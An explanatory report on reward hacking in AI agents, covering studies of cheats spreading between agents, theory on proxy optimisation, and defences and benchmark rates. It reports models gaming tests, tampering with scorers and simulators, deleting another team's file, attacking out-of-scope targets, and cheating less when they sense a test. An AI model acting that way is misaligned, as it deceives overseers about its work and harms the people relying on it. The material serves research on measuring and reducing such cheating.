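The other six models, all open, hacked in less than 1% of first attempts. Some may have been unwilling to copy the trick, and others unable. GPT-5.5 is capable, so its low rate on first attempts probably reflects unwillingness, but it hacked about a quarter of the time after its first attempt failed. When the source had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning, no model hacked in more than 2.1% of first attempts.

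The exploit could also spread through plans that one model wrote for another. When the Qwen source model wrote plans for other models to implement, Llama-3.3-70B hacked on up to 40.9% of problems. With plans from an ordinary planner, no model hacked on more than 1%.

Whether an exploit keeps spreading depends on how much honest work surrounds it. Suppose each agent sees $k$ passing solutions from the agent before it, and a small share $x$ of these are hacks. The chance of seeing one is about $kx$. If seeing one leads to a successful hack with probability $\theta_1$, and an agent that sees none solves the task with probability $u_0$, the share of hacks in the next agent's passing solutions is about

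$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}\, x$$

With $k = 5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.1$, the share grows by a quarter at each step if $u_0 = 0.4$, but shrinks by more than a third if $u_0 = 0.8$. In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks across the full set of problems, but on hard problems hacking continued in some chains after the original source was gone.

In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, hacks became more common and the agents justified them more persuasively in code comments. After six steps, the agents' code was also more likely than the original code to lead another model to hack. Qwen3-235B hacked in 87.1% of first attempts after seeing ten of these later solutions, compared with 15.6% after seeing ten from the Gemma model that had started the chain.

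In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found the same kind of copying in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the researcher told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing others' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most still copied the cheat when only its label changed from "accepted" to "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

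The cheating carried over to new problems. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat kept cheating, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others.

Both studies made copying attractive. Hu and colleagues told the models that the example solutions had passed the grader, and that any extra files would load before the tests ran. Vaid's setup made it clear to the agents that passing the visible tests was enough. The comparisons within each study are good evidence that exposure causes copying, but copying could be much less common where instructions clearly forbid it or honest solutions are plentiful.

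## When optimising a proxy still helps, and what reduces gaming

Most training on proxies still makes systems more useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an open model, built by the company Reflection, that made over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning. The model's scores rose steadily on benchmarks whose tasks were not in the training data. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, its score rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the training included any search tasks. A trick for fooling coding tests would hardly help with web searches, so the model had probably become better at the work itself.

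### When to stop training

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) works out when training should stop. It treats each policy as a point and each reward as a direction, using the same geometry that underlies the theorem on unhackable rewards.

The achievable policies fill a solid with flat faces. Suppose training starts inside it and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle $\theta$ between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises as well. Once training reaches a face, it can only slide along it, at some angle $\varphi$ to the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward points away from this new direction, and each unit of movement changes the two rewards by

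$$\Delta_{\text{proxy}} = \cos\varphi, \qquad \Delta_{\text{true}} = \cos(\varphi + \theta)$$

The true reward is therefore certain to keep rising only while $\varphi + \theta$ is below 90°. Suppose $\theta$ is 30°. Sliding along a face at 50° to the proxy raises the proxy by 0.64 per unit moved and the true reward by at least 0.17. On a face at 70°, the proxy still rises by 0.34, but the true reward may fall by up to 0.17, so training should stop there.

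To use this rule, the designer needs an upper limit on $\theta$, which they cannot work out from the proxy alone. A cautious limit of 80° would stop training at any face more than 10° from the proxy's direction, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

### Staying near a trusted policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan count a reward as a proxy only if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive in the situations that a trusted starting policy encounters. A designer could estimate $r$ by checking a sample of the policy's ordinary work.

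Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the starting policy. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus an unrelated part with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Optimisation may raise only the unrelated part, but how far it can do so depends on how much the policy has changed. This gives a guarantee:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

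Here $\chi^2$, the *chi-squared divergence*, measures the change in what the policy encounters and does. It is calculated by averaging how many times likelier each situation and action has become, over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracting 1. With $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of 0.5, a divergence of 0.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, while a divergence of 4 allows a true loss of up to 0.875.

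The usual KL penalty averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which understates extreme changes. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the policy made answers scoring above a million ten trillion times more likely, raising their frequency from once in $10^{18}$ attempts to once in 100,000. The KL divergence is about 0.0003, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

A KL penalty can also miss a change in where an agent ends up, because it usually compares the trained and starting policies' actions in each situation. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and training changes only the first, raising the probability of one choice from 1% to 100%. The average divergence per action is about 0.005, yet the agent may spend the other 999 actions in situations the starting policy rarely reached. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence between how often the two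 policies reach each situation and take each action there. This prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in four settings, including language model training.

Penalising distance from the starting policy helps little if that policy already cheats. Going from cheating in 10% of attempts to cheating in all of them requires a KL divergence of only 2.3. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score their models reached at a given distance from the starting policy. In their experiment, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

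### How much information a safe proxy needs

These methods protect a system by limiting how far it moves from familiar behaviour. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that has no such limit, knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy. In their example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for fewer power cuts and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

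Marklund and colleagues compare an agent that knows nothing, such as an untrained network, with a highly capable agent whose goal is unrelated to the designer's. The first does little good or harm, while the second could rearrange the world in ways the designer would hate. They assume that the second is far worse, and call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between the two.

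In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability $s$ and achievable with probability $a$. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability at least $t$, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

$$\frac{1}{a}\left[t \log_2 \frac{t}{s} + (1-t)\log_2\frac{1-t}{1-s}\right]$$

The part in brackets is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor $1/a$ arises because that outcome may be impossible, so the proxy also has to rank safe alternatives above unsafe ones. If $t$ is 0.5 and one outcome in 100 is safe, the part in brackets comes to 2.3 bits. If only one outcome in a billion is achievable, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A person choosing between two given outcomes provides at most one bit.

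Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one in 100 outcomes is safe, the bracket stays at 2.3 bits however detailed the descriptions are. The argument therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, or if any given outcome is even less likely to be achievable than in this example.

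The first theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, but someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second theorem lets what is learned about one outcome generalise perfectly to others in a known group of similar outcomes, but not to other groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be large, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. Both theorems also assume that the designer's preferences are unrelated to what is achievable, and that the proxy is fixed in advance. The paper suggests that one possible remedy is to learn people's preferences while the agent is working.

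Its third theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. It concerns an agent that chooses a mix of policies to maximise $\lambda$ times the expected proxy, minus the KL divergence of that mix from a starting mix, so $\lambda$ measures optimisation pressure. Each policy's probability is then proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\lambda \times \text{proxy}}$.

In an invented example, the agent starts with an equal mix of 1,000 policies. Of these, 500 have a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.6, and 499 have a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.4. The last policy is an exploit with a proxy score of 3 and a true value of −1.

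| Optimisation pressure, $\lambda$ | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 97.8% | 2.96 | −0.96 |

The theorem shows that even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting mix under some amount of pressure, provided some starting policies are really better than others. It does not give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right $\lambda$. In the example, the gain is small, and raising the pressure from 1 to 2 turns it into a loss.

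### Repairing the tasks

Developers can also remove exploits instead of limiting optimisation. Reflection filtered several million candidate tasks down to nearly one million. It cleaned version histories, graded code in a separate environment, and gave no reward to passing solutions that a model judged to be hacks. For terminal tasks, another agent received a list of known exploits and tried to get full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution. The developers discarded every task on which it succeeded. They also checked that a script that did nothing scored zero in all five runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes these steps but does not report how much any of them reduced hacking.

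*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested agents on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the functions that score the work. Making the environment more secure cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing the number of correct solutions. The rate must have fallen from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

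*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a program that looks for flaws in benchmarks and repairs them. On four benchmarks, it reduced the share of tasks open to hacking from nearly all to under 10%. That share measures what a determined attacker could do, so it is not comparable with Thaman's figure for how often agents actually cheat.

Blocking a shortcut doesn't necessarily stop models from looking for one. Cutting off internet access barely changed how often the models in Ludwig and colleagues' study tried to take a shortcut. But a failed attempt earns no reward, so training doesn't strengthen it. Filters against hidden image signals similarly make the unintended channel less useful.

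### Hidden tests, judges and instructions

Hidden tests stop an agent from passing by storing the expected answers, but they are less useful for detecting whether it tried. *EvilGenie* compared three ways to detect cheating on programming problems: tests the agent could not see, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. This makes sense because a program with an ordinary mistake can fail the hidden tests just as one with stored answers does.

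A judge that only cancels the reward for cheating may not deter it. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time and an exploit 90% of the time. If the judge catches a share $d$ of the exploits, cheating earns $0.9(1-d)$ on average, which is more than the 0.1 from honest work until $d$ reaches 89%. With an added penalty of 2, catching 28% was enough. But a harsher penalty does more harm when the judge punishes honest work by mistake, as it sometimes will. Vaid's agents also often copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected, so rejected work should stay out of any record that other agents can read.

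Instructions also reduce cheating, but not in every model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of passes involved cheating, so only 26.1% of attempts succeeded honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four the warnings increased cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which is more worrying. Permission prompts during training, discussed in the previous section, are meant instead to stop learned cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour.

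### Rewarding an honest "this cannot be done"

On an impossible task, an honest agent always scores zero, so a judge that only cancels rewards cannot earn an honest agent a higher reward than a cheating one. Reflection therefore discarded tasks that a strong model could not solve in a set number of attempts. This removes impossible tasks, but also some that are only very difficult.

Another approach is to reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Suppose a correct report earns 0.5 and a solution earns 1. If an agent thinks a task is 80% likely to be impossible, and would otherwise solve it half the time, its expected reward is 0.1 for an honest attempt and 0.4 for a report. An exploit now has a higher expected reward than a report only if it has more than a 40% chance of succeeding. If a difficult task is only 10% likely to be impossible, and the agent would otherwise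 solve it 30% of the time, the expected reward is 0.27 for an attempt and 0.05 for a report, so the agent should keep working.

If the reward for a correct report is too high, agents will give up on tasks they could have solved. If a correct report earned 1, an agent that thought a task 30% likely to be impossible would expect to earn more by reporting than by trying whenever its chance of solving the task, if possible, was below about 43%. The developer also has to know which tasks are impossible. One way to know is to make some tasks impossible deliberately, for example by withholding a file they require.

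### What exact checkers solve

Many exploits depend on a grader that accepts wrong work. A *proof assistant* is a program, such as Lean, that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. If the program works correctly and the proof adds no unproved assumptions, a persuasive but invalid argument gets no reward. More optimisation then produces more valid proofs, without the decline that Gao and colleagues saw under a learned judge.

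The remaining weakness is the statement to be proved. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that a sorting program's output is always in order. A program that returns an empty list satisfies this, and GenProg produced essentially that. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A statement can fail more subtly if its assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion then follows and the checker will accept a proof of a worthless result. Someone who understands the purpose still has to read the statement, though this is usually much easier than checking a long proof.

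Checking only the final answer is less secure, even in mathematics. Reflection graded mathematics answers with algebra software, and the original version of this grader rejected some correct answers because of their notation and accepted some wrong ones. Some reference answers were also wrong. The developers removed questions with easily guessed answers, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation and can teach a model to guess. They also removed questions that asked for proofs, which their checker could not grade.

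### The latest cheating rates

Reports from December 2026 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than rival models are based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios use 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

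| Model | Runs with cheating, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance. Differences between neighbours may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, so developers cannot easily train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tests measure how often finished models cheat in these scenarios, so they don't explain why the newer ones do better.

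Small changes to a task can change how often a model cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a "honeypot", a task that deliberately offers an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

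On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The two tied in Gray Swan's test, so the choice of scenarios greatly affects the results. In another test, peralice took a programming task with a known flaw and raised the target score until it was hard to reach. Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw by doing much of its work outside the part of the program that the test measured.

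This was a few days' work, which peralice calls very tentative. The honeypot result comes from adding one sentence to one task, the change peralice had found most telling in earlier tests. That sentence could have been a hint about what the tester wanted, much as a definition changed GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in the chess test. But if Fable 5.2 cheats less because it recognises a test of its behaviour, public benchmarks may underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary use. Testers could check for this by running the same tasks with and without such a sentence.

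A low rate on ordinary tasks is also weak evidence of a low rate on unusual ones. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor in simulated hacking tasks with its protective filters turned off. The model attacked targets outside the task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra may behave better, but Gray Swan's figure comes from different tasks, so it can't show whether that is true.
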